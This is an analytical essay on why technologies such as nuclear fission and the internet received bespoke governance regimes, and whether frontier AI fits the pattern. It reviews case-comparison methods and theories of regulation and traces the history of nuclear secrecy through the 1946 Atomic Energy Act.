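# Why some technologies were given their own system of governance, and whether frontier AI fits the pattern

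## What exceptional governance is and how its causes can be studied

Exceptional governance means governing one technology through rules or institutions made specially for it, in place of the general law that would otherwise apply. Most technologies are not governed this way. A firm that sells a new power drill, for example, faces the same product-safety rules, contract law and courts as every other toolmaker.

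The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made the U.S. government the owner of all fissionable material, the plutonium and enriched uranium that fuel bombs and reactors. Fifty years later, Congress also wrote special law for the internet, but this law reduced legal constraints by shielding operators from most liability for what their users posted. The provision, commonly known as Section 230, appears in the U.S. Code as *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*.

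People often explain why these two technologies got their own system of governance, and the power drill did not, by listing features of the technology: it can't be taken back once it is out, it moves faster than legislatures, it acts on its own, it has military uses, and it frightens experts. People now cite the same features to argue for special rules on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. If those features caused the earlier regimes, finding them in frontier AI is a reason to expect governments to treat it specially. They are much weaker evidence if something else was the cause. Neither result would settle whether special rules are a good idea, since governments can adopt bad rules for reasons that are easy to trace.

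### Three tests for a bespoke regime

A bespoke regime is a set of rules or institutions made for one technology and departing from the general law. Three yes-or-no questions make that checkable:

1. Does the technology have a body or a treaty dedicated to it?
2. Do the rules control who may make or release the technology, and not only how people use it?
3. Do the rules depart from ordinary liability or product law?

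A speed limit fails the second test because it governs how people drive cars that anyone may buy. The 1946 Act passes because it barred private parties from owning plants that produce fissionable material, except small research facilities. The Act also set up a five-member Atomic Energy Commission, which answers the first question, and it departed from ordinary product law by allowing only the government to own the material.

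An exemption meets the third test as well as a burden does. Section 230 and state ownership of plutonium both count because both depart from ordinary law, which would have let courts decide case by case when a website shares liability for a libel. Congress took most of that question away from the courts. Counting only burdens would wrongly suggest that legislators left the internet alone, when they wrote a rule for it.

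A technology that passes none of the tests is under ordinary law, and one that passes all three has a bespoke regime in the full sense. If it passes only one or two, it matters which. The answers hold only for a given country and date. For example, Congress gave up the US government's blanket title to nuclear material in August 1964, according to a note to the US Code reproduced by CustomsMobile. Much also depends on how one defines "the technology". An aviation authority is a dedicated body for aircraft, but not for autopilots. When assessing autopilots, it is sensible to apply the tests to the autopilot itself and treat the aviation authority as part of the law that already existed.

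### Five features, and what people believed about them

The candidate causes need definitions too.

- Irreversibility: nobody can undo the harm, or the spread of the technology itself, in any useful time. PCBs, once common in electrical equipment, still contaminate river sediment decades after manufacturers stopped making them.
- Speed: the technology improves, spreads or causes harm quickly compared with how fast institutions can respond. Rental electric scooters reached the pavements of many cities in 2018 before the councils had any rule about parking them.
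- Autonomy: the technology acts, or reproduces itself, without a person deciding each step. A landmine needs nobody to fire it.
- Dual use: the same knowledge or equipment serves both peaceful and hostile purposes. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, and the German army released it as a poison gas at Ypres in 1915.
- Expert alarm: people with recognised knowledge of the technology warn publicly of serious harm, as the biologist Rachel Carson did about pesticides in 1962.

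Among these features, speed and expert alarm depend partly on things other than the technology itself. Speed is judged relative to the legislature, so an ordinary technology can seem fast if the legislature is slow. Expert alarm depends on someone raising it, as Rachel Carson did about pesticides, and a dangerous technology may have no one who does.

Crootof and Ard (2021), in *Structuring Techlaw*, would object to the whole list. They describe an "exceptionalist" habit among lawyers, who look for something special about a technology and argue that it needs new law if they find it and that existing law will do if they don't. In their view, any technology can unsettle the law, and how badly it does so depends as much on the legal system and society as on the technology's design. They mean this as advice to lawyers, but it is also a rival explanation of the history. Perhaps fission and the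 internet got different rules because industry and politics had changed between 1946 and 1996.

Legislators' decisions also depend on what they believed about a technology at the time, since they can act on a danger that later turns out to be small or ignore a real one. Some of these beliefs are on record. In the opening section of the 1946 Act, Congress described atomic energy as dual-use, calling the military significance of the bomb "evident" and writing that the effect of civilian uses "cannot now be determined". The findings at the start of Section 230 are more optimistic. Internet services had flourished "with a minimum of government regulation", according to the U.S. Code, and the policy was to keep their market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". However, legislators write such preambles for the public, and the reasons they give may not be the ones that won the votes. Drafts,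 minutes and private letters are better evidence where they survive.

The real feature still matters afterwards. If a technology is physically impossible to contain, rules to contain it will fail, whatever their drafters believed.

### Inferring a cause from five cases

Five technologies give a useful range of outcomes: nuclear fission, recombinant DNA (which joins genetic material from different organisms), CFCs (the refrigerants and spray-can gases that damage the ozone layer), aviation automation, and the internet. Nobody can rerun any of these histories with one feature removed. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argues that analysts have only two strategies when experiments are impossible. They can look for other actual cases in which the supposed cause was absent, or imagine it absent in the same case and ask what would have happened.

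Comparing actual cases is the more familiar approach. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate the simplest version with four pupils who fell ill after eating different lunches. All four had eaten coleslaw, so the coleslaw is the suspected cause. The philosopher John Stuart Mill called this the method of agreement. His method of difference compares two cases that are alike in everything except one possible cause, to see whether the outcome differs.

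Lieberson (1991), in *Small N's and big conclusions*, lists four things an analyst must assume to use both methods on a handful of cases: that causes always produce their effects rather than just usually, that nothing has been measured wrongly, that there is only one cause, and that causes do not interact. These assumptions could easily fail in the coleslaw example. A pupil may misremember lunch, two dishes may have been bad, or the coleslaw may upset only some stomachs. For technologies, the most worrying assumption is that causes do not interact. Irreversibility, for example, might lead to special rules only where a few firms make the product and a government can find them all.

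Five cases are also too few to determine how much each of five features mattered. Fearon gives the formula for degrees of freedom as the number of cases, minus the number of explanatory variables, minus one, which here is 5 − 5 − 1 = −1. When the result is negative, many different weightings of the features fit the record equally well. Five yes-or-no features can combine in 32 ways, and five cases can show at most five of them.

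Matching cases carefully does not fix the method. Suppose experts had warned about fission but not about the internet, and someone concludes that the warnings caused the difference in rules. That comparison sets the treatment of fission with warnings against the treatment of the internet without them. To isolate the effect of the warnings, we would need to know how fission would have been treated without them. The internet can stand in for that missing case only if fission without warnings would have received the internet's rules, which is hard to believe of a technology that had just destroyed two cities. Seawright's *Beyond Mill* (2018) sets out this condition formally and applies it to two conservative American billionaires, David Koch and John Menard, who share a country, a class and most of their politics. Even they differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate a cause.

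Seawright still favors comparing cases. Comparison sharpens definitions, suggests how widely a cause might operate, and helps build theories about when that cause matters more or less. It can also refute strong claims. For example, one bespoke regime created without expert alarm would disprove the claim that governments *never* create such regimes without it. Exceptions alone, however many, do not refute the weaker claim that alarm makes a regime more likely.

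The study therefore has to rely heavily on evidence from inside each case. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes the standard technique, in which an investigator follows the sequence of decisions and looks for evidence that would distinguish one hypothesis from another. Some evidence provides a "hoop test", which a hypothesis must pass to remain viable. If expert warnings caused a law, the warnings must have reached the lawmakers before they settled on it, and if they arrived later, the hypothesis is ruled out. Passing the test proves little, since many things happen before a vote. Other evidence is a "smoking gun", such as a minute in which a minister drops an objection and gives the scientists' letter as the reason. Finding it confirms the hypothesis, while failing to find it weakens the hypothesis only a little, because ministers do not minute everything. Collier warns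 against treating these categories rigidly, and in a note added in 2019 he points to later work that replaces them with degrees of probability. He also stresses in the note that rival explanations need not exclude each other. For example, alarm may have put a technology on the agenda while the scarcity of some material made control practical.

Asking what would have happened otherwise is the riskiest of these methods and also the hardest to avoid. Fearon opens with a nuclear example, Kenneth Waltz's claim that the United States and the Soviet Union would have towered over other states even "had the atom never been split". Nobody can observe that world, or observe whether Congress would have nationalised fissionable material if physicists had first built a reactor in peacetime, with no bomb in view. Fearon mainly asks that people make such arguments openly and defend them, and he gives no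 firm verdict on whether they are sound in general. In practice, researchers defend them through process tracing, using evidence such as drafts of the bill or the positions its sponsors held before the bomb became public.

### Picking the cases and knowing the ending

Studies of regulation that cover only the technologies governments regulated have the same problem as the nurse in the coleslaw story, who saw only the pupils who fell ill. If every healthy child in the school had eaten coleslaw too, she would have no evidence that it caused the illness.

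*How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) shows how badly this can mislead. Scholars of development had studied five fast-growing economies (Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico), noticed that all five governments repressed labour, and concluded that repression helps growth. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with growth per head from 1960 to 1982. Among seven East Asian countries, repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. In a wider sample that included slow-growing countries, where governments repressed labour just as often, it accounted for 7%, and the relationship was slightly negative.

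Seawright notes that other scholars have disputed this line of criticism. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, observes that the argument sometimes stalls over what the outcome is and which cases belong in the comparison. The choice of outcome matters for the five technologies because all of them attracted some regulation, which makes the set nearly useless if that is the outcome. They do vary if the outcome is a score on the three tests, since aviation automation arrived under an existing licensing system and the internet got relief instead of restriction.

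The five technologies are all famous, though, and choosing famous cases is itself a form of selection. Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013) raise this problem in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, responding to the political scientist David Vogel, who had argued from prominent cases that Europe overtook the United States in regulatory caution after 1990. They compiled a list of 2,878 risks, drew 100 at random, and found the full reversal that Vogel described in five of them. Vogel replied that he had meant important risks caused by business. On a preliminary recount, about 80 of the 100 were caused by business, and only 6% of those showed the reversal. Wiener and colleagues were defending their own book, but their results are a good reason to be cautious about generalizing from a few well-known cases.

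Choosing five technologies at random would not help. Seawright and Gerring (2008) warn in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research* that very small random samples bring serious problems of their own. All five could be technologies, such as kitchen appliances, that were never given their own system of governance.

The remaining problem is hindsight, since anyone who reads about fission or CFCs today knows how those cases turned out. Fischhoff, in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), gave students a short account of an obscure episode, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Students who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Across 24 such comparisons, some of them with false endings, telling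 students that an outcome had occurred always raised their estimate of its likelihood, and on average roughly doubled the odds. It also changed which facts they considered important. Students who thought the British had won found it highly relevant that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses", but those who thought the British had lost found it much less so.

This second effect is more worrying for a history of regulation, because a warning that preceded a treaty will seem more important than the same warning where no treaty followed. The size of the bias is unsettled. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful replication from 2021, with 890 participants, and two failed ones, one of them from 2025. Whatever its size, historians can guard against the bias with little effort by relying on documents written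 before anyone knew the outcome and by looking just as hard for warnings that no treaty followed.

### What other kinds of evidence can add

Theories of regulation can identify which conditions to look for and where two explanations would predict different things, but they can't show which causes operated in 1946. Detailed histories can come close to showing this, but Wiener and colleagues describe case studies as usually sound about the case and weak beyond it. Their own random sample of 100 risks supported statements about risks in general, but they could score only the official standards for all 100, and had to leave out the politics behind those standards and how far they were enforced. A comparison across many technologies can therefore show that a feature and a regime tend to occur together, but usually not how one led to the other.

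Surveys measure what the public fears and what rules it says it wants. They don't show whether officials listened, and answers collected after a law has passed may partly reflect the law. Observers can check which of the five features frontier AI has, and which rules governments have adopted so far, without being biased by knowing the outcome. But because the regime for frontier AI is still under dispute, it cannot yet confirm any explanation of how regimes come about.

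## Theories of why some technologies get their own rules

Scholars have explained bespoke regimes by the features of the technology, by how early governments act, by the influence of specialists, by disasters, and by who gains or loses. A single history can seem to fit several of these explanations, so we need to know what each one rules out to choose between them. For example, Crootof and Ard recount that Americans knew of health risks from leaded petrol in the 1920s, but the industry's lobbyists held off regulation for more than fifty years. Someone could attribute the delay to the lobbyists, to the millions of cars already built for the fuel, or to the experts who had set the limit for safe exposure too high.

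### The device or the law around it

The account based on features grew out of a debate among lawyers in the 1990s. Some early enthusiasts argued that the internet was a separate sovereign that no existing legal system could govern. The judge Frank Easterbrook replied by comparing a course on internet law to one on "the law of the horse". Many cases involve horses, such as those about sales or kicks, but the principles that settle them come from the general law of contract and injury.

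Calo (2015), in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, takes a position between these two. He calls a technology exceptional when its spread into the mainstream forces broad changes to law or institutions, either to preserve society's existing balance of values or, where needed, to replace it. A few new statutes are not enough. Dozens of American states already had laws about robots when he wrote, which he treats as a very weak kind of exceptionalism.

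The process starts when a new technology has a few qualities that earlier ones lacked. People use it in ways the old rules did not anticipate, those rules stop protecting what they used to protect, and lawmakers or judges rebuild them. For example, robots can injure people and behave in ways their makers did not foresee. In injury law, liability usually depends on whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm, so the victim of a robot's unforeseen behaviour might have nobody to sue. Calo suggests that courts may come to rely less on foreseeability, and that robots may need their own government agency. His historical examples include the smallpox vaccine and radio, for which Congress created the Federal Radio Commission in the 1920s.

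This theory describes what law a technology *needs*. It explains what law a technology gets only if lawmakers notice the need and act on it. Fission also fits the mainstreaming condition poorly, since Congress wrote the rules for fission in 1946, before it knew what the civilian uses would be.

Jones (2017), in *Does Technology Drive Law?*, argues that if the theory is right and a technology's attributes drive the law, the same sequence should appear wherever the technology arrives: new capabilities, strain on the old law, then the necessary legal change. She finds that it doesn't. Section 230 exists only in the United States, and other countries have held platforms liable once the operator knows about unlawful content. The United States granted a patent on the OncoMouse, a mouse engineered to develop cancer. Canada's Supreme Court refused one, although the two countries' patent statutes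 use almost identical language.

Jones's most interesting case is the camera. When Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis published the 1890 article to which lawyers often trace the American right to privacy, photography was still about twenty years from becoming a mass pastime. The Kodak, which lawyers often say prompted the article, cost $25, and developing a roll of film cost another $10. Warren and Brandeis were anticipating mass photography, and they were also reacting to an increasingly invasive press. Jones concludes that lawyers, officials and interested companies decide what counts as new, a process she calls the legal construction of technology. Balkin had already argued against Calo, in *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015), that a technology has no essential characteristics apart from how people use it.

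These cases refute the idea that a device dictates one legal result, but they don't show that its features are irrelevant. Genetic engineering forced judges in both countries to decide whether a living thing can be an invention, which a new tractor would not have done. The American case concerned a bacterium and the Canadian one concerned the mouse. Perhaps the feature raised the question and local politics determined how each country answered it. Jones acknowledges that the older approach can detect an effect of technology on law and that hers is poorly suited to finding one. Her theory would be hard to defend if countries with very different legal cultures kept arriving at the same special rules for the same technology.

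Crootof and Ard focus on the legal doubts a technology creates rather than on the technology itself, and they distinguish three kinds. A self-driving car may raise all three when the speed limit was written for human drivers. Application uncertainty is doubt about whether the limit applies to the car at all. Normative uncertainty is doubt about whether it should apply, since a limit meant to allow for slow human reactions loses its purpose, while one meant to save fuel does not. The third kind is doubt about who should decide, because courts can stretch a rule but not make general law, legislators lack expertise, and a road-safety agency may know little about robots.

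This last kind, institutional uncertainty, leads most directly to a new regulatory body. In the 1880s Congress wanted to control railway rates but could not calculate the right prices itself, and it doubted that judges working case by case would be competent or quick enough, so it created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887. If gaps in existing institutions are the cause, even a very novel technology should not get a new regulator when a capable one already covers its field, and a case where it did would count against the explanation.

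### Too early to know, too late to act

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described what he called the dilemma of control. People can change a technology while it is young, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the car, whose design was easy to alter in 1908, when nobody could foresee the smog or the leaded petrol. By the time everyone could see the problems seventy years later, whole cities depended on cars.

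A technology becomes hard to change partly because other technologies come to depend on it, so changing it means changing them too. Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how a technology also attracts defenders with an interest in its survival as it spreads. Genus and Stirling add some of Collingridge's own warning signs, including long lead times, very large units and high capital costs.

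The dilemma implies that strict rules for a single technology come either early, when there is little evidence to base them on, or late, when they are slow and expensive to impose. A quick, cheap phase-out of a product already in use everywhere would contradict this, as would early rules that proved well targeted for reasons other than luck.

Collingridge advised preferring technologies whose mistakes are cheap to correct. In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, Croy (1996) identifies a problem with this advice. Keeping correction cheap costs money in advance, and nobody can say how much is worth spending without some forecast of how bad the mistakes will be, which Collingridge says is unavailable. Croy's answer is that foresight comes in degrees. In 1990, for instance, people could predict the effects of electric cars far better than anyone in 1908 could have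 predicted those of petrol cars.

Parson also argues that even when a factory process is new, its fumes usually do harm in ways that chemists already understand and regulators have tools to address. The dilemma is worse when scientists discover that an old product does harm in a way they hadn't known about, as they did with CFCs, because the industry is already large and people can still honestly dispute the science.

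Parson also separates knowledge from control, and finds that one can be strong where the other is weak. Engineers struggle to calculate the chance of a reactor meltdown. But reactors are fairly few and run by competent organisations, and hardly anyone opposes strict safety in principle, so regulators can add precautions without a precise estimate. Researchers' experiments can be even harder to assess, but their funders can attach conditions or stop them. Parson counts both as successes, but admits that a few decades without catastrophe might be luck.

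He is pessimistic about loose collections of techniques that the public calls by one name, including nanotechnology, synthetic biology and artificial intelligence. A rule aimed at the name may cover harmless uses and miss dangerous ones. He argues that a technology's age matters less than whether it has a control point, such as a small number of plants or a single source of money.

### Specialists with access

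Experts can also influence governments in less public ways than by raising an alarm. In his *Introduction* (1992) to a journal issue on *epistemic communities*, the political scientist Peter Haas argued that these networks of specialists can change how states understand their own interests. Members of such a network share beliefs about what causes a problem, which values are at stake, how to test a claim, and what governments should do.

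In Haas's account, officials face a technical problem they cannot judge for themselves, so they ask specialists. By explaining what causes what, the specialists define the problem. They then propose policies and identify points on which governments could reach a deal. Some of them take posts in the resulting bodies, where their view of the problem lasts after the original scare has passed. Haas applied the idea to the ozone treaty in the same journal issue.

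Nuclear arms control is a useful example because no leader had seen a nuclear war in which both sides had nuclear weapons. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argues that leaders therefore based their expectations on abstract models built by an American network of strategists and scientists, and that the idea of arms control spread from the United States to other countries.

If Haas is right, officials should change their position after taking the specialists' advice, and the eventual rules should resemble what the specialists proposed. Scientists who warn the newspapers but have no access to ministers should achieve little. A regime that governments adopted before the relevant specialists agreed, or against their advice, would be evidence against his theory. So would a united, well-connected network of specialists that failed to influence the rules.

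*Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) says that most of the research behind the theory looks narrowly at groups of scientists and at single cases. That research leaves open how often epistemic communities fail.

Specialists can also delay rules. Collingridge worried about fields in which a few experts dominate. Genus and Stirling give his example of Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. An official who trusted Kehoe would have had a reason to leave leaded petrol unregulated. So even where policy follows expert advice, a theory still has to explain why the government listened to some experts and not others.

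### Disasters, and dangers that give no warning

Governments often have expert advice for years without acting on it. The political scientist John Kingdon explained this by describing three streams that mostly run separately: problems that people complain about, proposals that specialists have ready, and the political mood. Now and then the three come together and a "policy window" opens briefly. An advocate with a proposal ready can then get it adopted.

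A disaster can open the window for new rules. Thomas Birkland calls an event a "focusing event" if it is sudden, rare and harmful, and the public and officials learn about it at about the same time. His book *After Disaster* (1997) compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill of 1989 ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill legislation. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results, because its damage was invisible and both sides in the nuclear debate had already made up their minds.

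That contrast shows why the theory is hard to test. Whether or not a disaster leads to a law, one can explain the result afterwards by saying that the window was open or shut. To avoid this circular reasoning, a historian has to establish beforehand whether a proposal was ready and whether the politics were favourable. Birkland has since criticised his own earlier account as too mechanical, and Kingdon's idea of a focusing event as too broad. The theory's one clear prediction is that bespoke rules follow soon after a visible event, so anticipatory rules without such an event count against it.

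A theory of why some technologies get their own rules also has to explain long periods when policy barely changes. For this, Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) draws on Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who argued in 1993 that an established group can control both how people define an issue and which institutions may deal with it. They called this a policy monopoly. Little changes while the monopoly lasts, but policy can change a great deal at once when it breaks.

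If governments wait for disasters before acting, they will handle some dangers very badly. *The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) is about catastrophes so rare that nobody has lived through one. Wiener's name for the problem plays on the tragedy of the commons, in which people jointly ruin something they share, such as a fishery. Fishermen can see the catch shrinking and learn from it, but people may not learn anything in time from a catastrophe that happens once.

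Wiener (2010), in *Risk and Regulatory Policy*, gives several reasons why the most extreme dangers are neglected. He lists global financial collapse, engineered pandemics and asteroid strikes as possible cases. People judge a danger by how easily an example comes to mind, and for these dangers no example exists. People also go numb at very large death tolls, so a threat to millions does not worry them in proportion. The prospect of punishment does little to deter the institutions responsible, because they might not survive the disaster or might expect a bailout. Wiener concludes that although the public often worries more than experts do about unusual but memorable dangers, it will worry less than experts do about the most extreme ones.

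His list also includes risks that turned out differently. One was that astronauts would bring back harmful organisms from the Moon, and NASA quarantined the first crews to land there. Another was that a particle collider might create something that would destroy the Earth. Parson describes the intensive expert reviews of that risk at Brookhaven in New York State and at CERN near Geneva. No warning event had occurred in either case, but the people who took the danger seriously could go directly to the organisation in charge, without first having to alarm the public. The prediction that governments neglect such risks therefore seems most reliable where many separate actors would have to be restrained.

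Wiener does not think every imaginable catastrophe needs its own rules. The number of possible scenarios grows as their probability shrinks, and a precaution against one can make another more likely.

### Who gains and who pays

The last explanation is that a technology gets its own rules when powerful firms or states want them, or at least tolerate them. The reasoning comes from public-choice theory, which applies economics to politics. Suppose a product does a little harm to each of fifty million people and earns large profits for four companies. Each company has much more reason to lobby than any single victim does. Crootof and Ard illustrate this with leaded petrol.

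They also point out that legislators' mistakes are not all equally likely to be corrected. The makers of a safe product will fight to lift a mistaken restriction, but the people harmed by a product that was wrongly left alone may never organise. We would therefore expect the strict rules that survive to be mostly those that powerful firms don't mind.

Some firms have wanted regulation. In the 1880s, the railways joined the public in pressing Congress to act against unfair competition. Calo treats the radio commission as a way of preserving human values when a new medium appeared, but in a footnote he quotes the legal scholar Tim Wu, who called its successor "among the most useful tools of domination that industry has ever invented". Accident law can also be read in both ways. Calo credits the railway with the rapid spread of negligence, the rule that an injured person must show the defendant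 was careless. Crootof and Ard note that this rule made it harder for victims to win compensation, and that judges may have adopted it partly to protect young industries.

Politicians have interests too. Congress passed a law on deepfakes, realistic fake videos made with AI, roughly a year after the public first heard of them. The law required the intelligence services to report foreign deepfakes aimed at American elections, a danger members of Congress could easily imagine facing themselves.

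Having few producers makes a technology practical to control, but it doesn't explain why those producers would have an interest in agreeing to it. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, observe that billions of people may have used CFC sprays, yet concerted action by a few manufacturers was enough to limit the damage. A small group can also organise very effectively against a rule.

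Historians need evidence from before the vote of what firms wanted, because inferring it from the law that passed would make the theory circular. If the theory is right, the main producers or the leading states drop their opposition before the rule passes, usually because they have found a substitute or because the rule would hurt a rival. A costly rule that passed while all of them still opposed it would be a serious counterexample.

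| Explanation | Who acts | When | In what form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of the technology | Legislators and courts | After the technology enters wide use and the old rules fail | Systematic legal change, similar from country to country |
| Legal construction | Whoever defines the technology in each country | At no fixed stage, sometimes before it spreads | Different rules for the same device |
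| Institutional gaps | Legislators | When existing bodies lack the competence or authority | A new agency |
| Timing | Regulators | Early on thin evidence, or late at high cost | Broad precautions if early, slow and partial limits if late |
| Expert networks | Officials and the specialists they consult | After the specialists agree and gain access | Rules close to the specialists' proposals |
| Focusing events | Politicians, and advocates with a proposal ready | Soon after a sudden, visible harm | Reactive rules |
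| Tragedy of the uncommons | Specialists, if anyone | Rarely before the catastrophe | Usually no regime |
| Interests | Large firms and powerful states | When they gain from a rule or can bear its cost | Rules or exemptions that suit them |

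## Nuclear fission: secrecy, state ownership and international inspection

Governments have made three sets of special rules for nuclear fission, and people often talk about them as one. Secrecy laws restrict what anyone may publish about atomic weapons and the material in them. Reactor-safety rules determine who may build and run a power plant. Non-proliferation rules, mostly treaties backed by inspection, are meant to keep more countries from getting nuclear weapons. A government can relax one set while keeping the others, as the United States is now doing with reactor safety.

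### Why the material is hard to make

When a neutron hits a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus can split, releasing energy and two or three neutrons. If on average at least one of those neutrons splits another nucleus, the result is a self-sustaining chain reaction. A reactor holds the average at one. In a bomb, the number of splitting nuclei roughly doubles at each step, and about eighty doublings are enough to split a kilogram of uranium in less than a millionth of a second.

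Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. The two are chemically almost identical, so an enrichment plant has to sort them repeatedly by a weight difference of about 1%. The other bomb material is plutonium, which forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. Chemists can extract it from the used fuel, but the fuel is so radioactive that they have to work by remote control behind thick shielding.

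Rosenthal and Stern (2019), excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, call getting fissile material the most important and most difficult step in making a nuclear weapon. This step gave governments a point of control because it requires uranium ore and large plants, which are harder to hide than an equation sent to a colleague abroad.

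### Szilard's attempt to stop publication

Before those plants existed, people could control only information. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began thinking about chain reactions in 1933. He patented his ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested that nuclear physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only with one another. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, recounts that leading British physicists thought Szilard's chain reaction unworkable and suspected he wanted money from the patent.

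News of uranium fission reached New York in January 1939, and Szilard took his proposal to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Fermi replied "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be conservative, Szilard later recalled, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

In March, teams at Columbia and in Paris independently found that fission releases neutrons. Fermi reluctantly agreed to hold back the Columbia papers. Szilard's friends won promises of support for a plan to delay publication from two prominent British physicists and a competing laboratory in Washington, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts. Authors would still send papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them.

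The French physicist Frédéric Joliot refused to join the pact in early April. He believed in open science, and he feared that if others published first, his team would lose money for research on nuclear power. As far as he knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia were behind the pact. A newspaper service had also wrongly reported that Americans had published his result. Weart thinks the French might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them.

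Joliot's team published its estimate of the number of neutrons released per fission on 22 April 1939. Scientists in Britain and Germany soon wrote to their governments about uranium, and both governments began supporting research.

A year later, secrecy worked. Under pressure from his university, Fermi withheld his finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and could therefore be used in a reactor. German scientists measured carbon's absorption wrongly, gave up on it and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen they never got enough of. Louis Turner of Princeton held back a paper predicting that reactors could make the element later named plutonium. But in June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published the first step of that process. They had not seen its connection to bombs, and other scientists protested. Within weeks Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had persuaded journals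 to send all fission papers to a committee of physicists before printing them.

The physicists knew more in 1940 than in 1939, but the war was the larger change. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, and that the country was now "essentially on a war basis". Scientists in Britain, France and Germany had also stopped publishing once war broke out, so an American who did the same had less reason to fear losing credit to a European. The government contributed almost nothing to this secrecy, and in April 1940 an admiral told Szilard that the physicists could censor themselves if they thought it necessary.

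### From the Manhattan Project to the 1946 Act

The Army's Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, later made secrecy official. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill considered telling the world about the project in order to negotiate international control. They rejected the idea in a memorandum, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), and ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities.

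The same month, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the scientists who oversaw government weapons research, advised that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, thought the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, according to OSTI, the Energy Department's scientific information office. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States.

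In June 1945 a group of project scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck and including Szilard, sent a report to the Secretary of War. The *Franck Report* (Franck et al., 1945) said that the only reason to treat nuclear power differently from the rest of physics was its possible use for "political pressure in peace and sudden destruction in war". The scientists expected secrecy to protect the country for only a few years, and they thought cornering the world's uranium would fail because the Soviet Union almost certainly had its own deposits. They asked the government to demonstrate the bomb on a desert or barren island before using it on Japan, and to seek international control. Inspectors could ration ore, or allow unlimited production and keep "exact bookkeeping on the fate of each pound of uranium mined". On 21 June the Interim Committee, which advised the Secretary of War on the bomb,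 decided against a demonstration.

The Interim Committee's minutes (1945) show that members discussed a draft bill for an atomic energy commission on 19 July, three days after the first test explosion in New Mexico and eighteen days before Hiroshima. Bush and Conant wanted only civilians on the commission, but General Kenneth Royall, who had helped draft the bill, wanted strong military representation and thought it would make Congress act faster.

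Truman sent Congress a message arguing for the law on 3 October (Truman Library, 1945). He called his proposals "drastic and far reaching" and justified them by forces of nature "too dangerous to fit into any of our usual concepts". He also wanted to act quickly because governments could no longer rely on "the slow progress of time" to work out controls between nations. Another worry was the government's two vast plants, in Washington State and Tennessee. Many of the people who ran them were preparing to leave because nobody knew what would happen to the project.

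Many project scientists opposed the bill that Truman supported, even though Bush, Conant and Groves had testified for it. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement in December. Groves objected to its weak security provisions and to civilian custody of the weapons, but Congress passed it the following summer.

The 1946 Act gave the U.S. government ownership of all fissionable material and required a licence to transfer uranium ore once it had been mined. It also restricted all data about making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using that material for power, except what the new Atomic Energy Commission chose to release. Americans may ordinarily publish what they like unless the government can justify stopping them, but the Act reversed that presumption for an entire field of physics. Anyone who passed on this "restricted data" in order to injure the United States could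 face the death penalty. The Act also cancelled patents useful only for atomic weapons or for producing fissionable material.

The secrecy rules continued what *Security Classification of Information* describes as the Manhattan Project's "comprehensive, rigid controls". State ownership was also a continuation, since in 1946 the government already owned the industry. No private company had a reactor or an enrichment plant to lose, so the usual opposition to a government seizure did not arise.

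### How much Hiroshima mattered

Physicists had imposed censorship in 1940, and officials had drafted the commission bill before the bombing of Hiroshima. In his first public statement about the bomb, Truman promised to recommend a commission to control atomic power, as the text in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Truman Reports, "It is an Atomic Bomb"* shows. These dates rule out the strongest form of a common explanation of the rules, which is that the destruction of Hiroshima shocked governments into acting after they had ignored the scientists.

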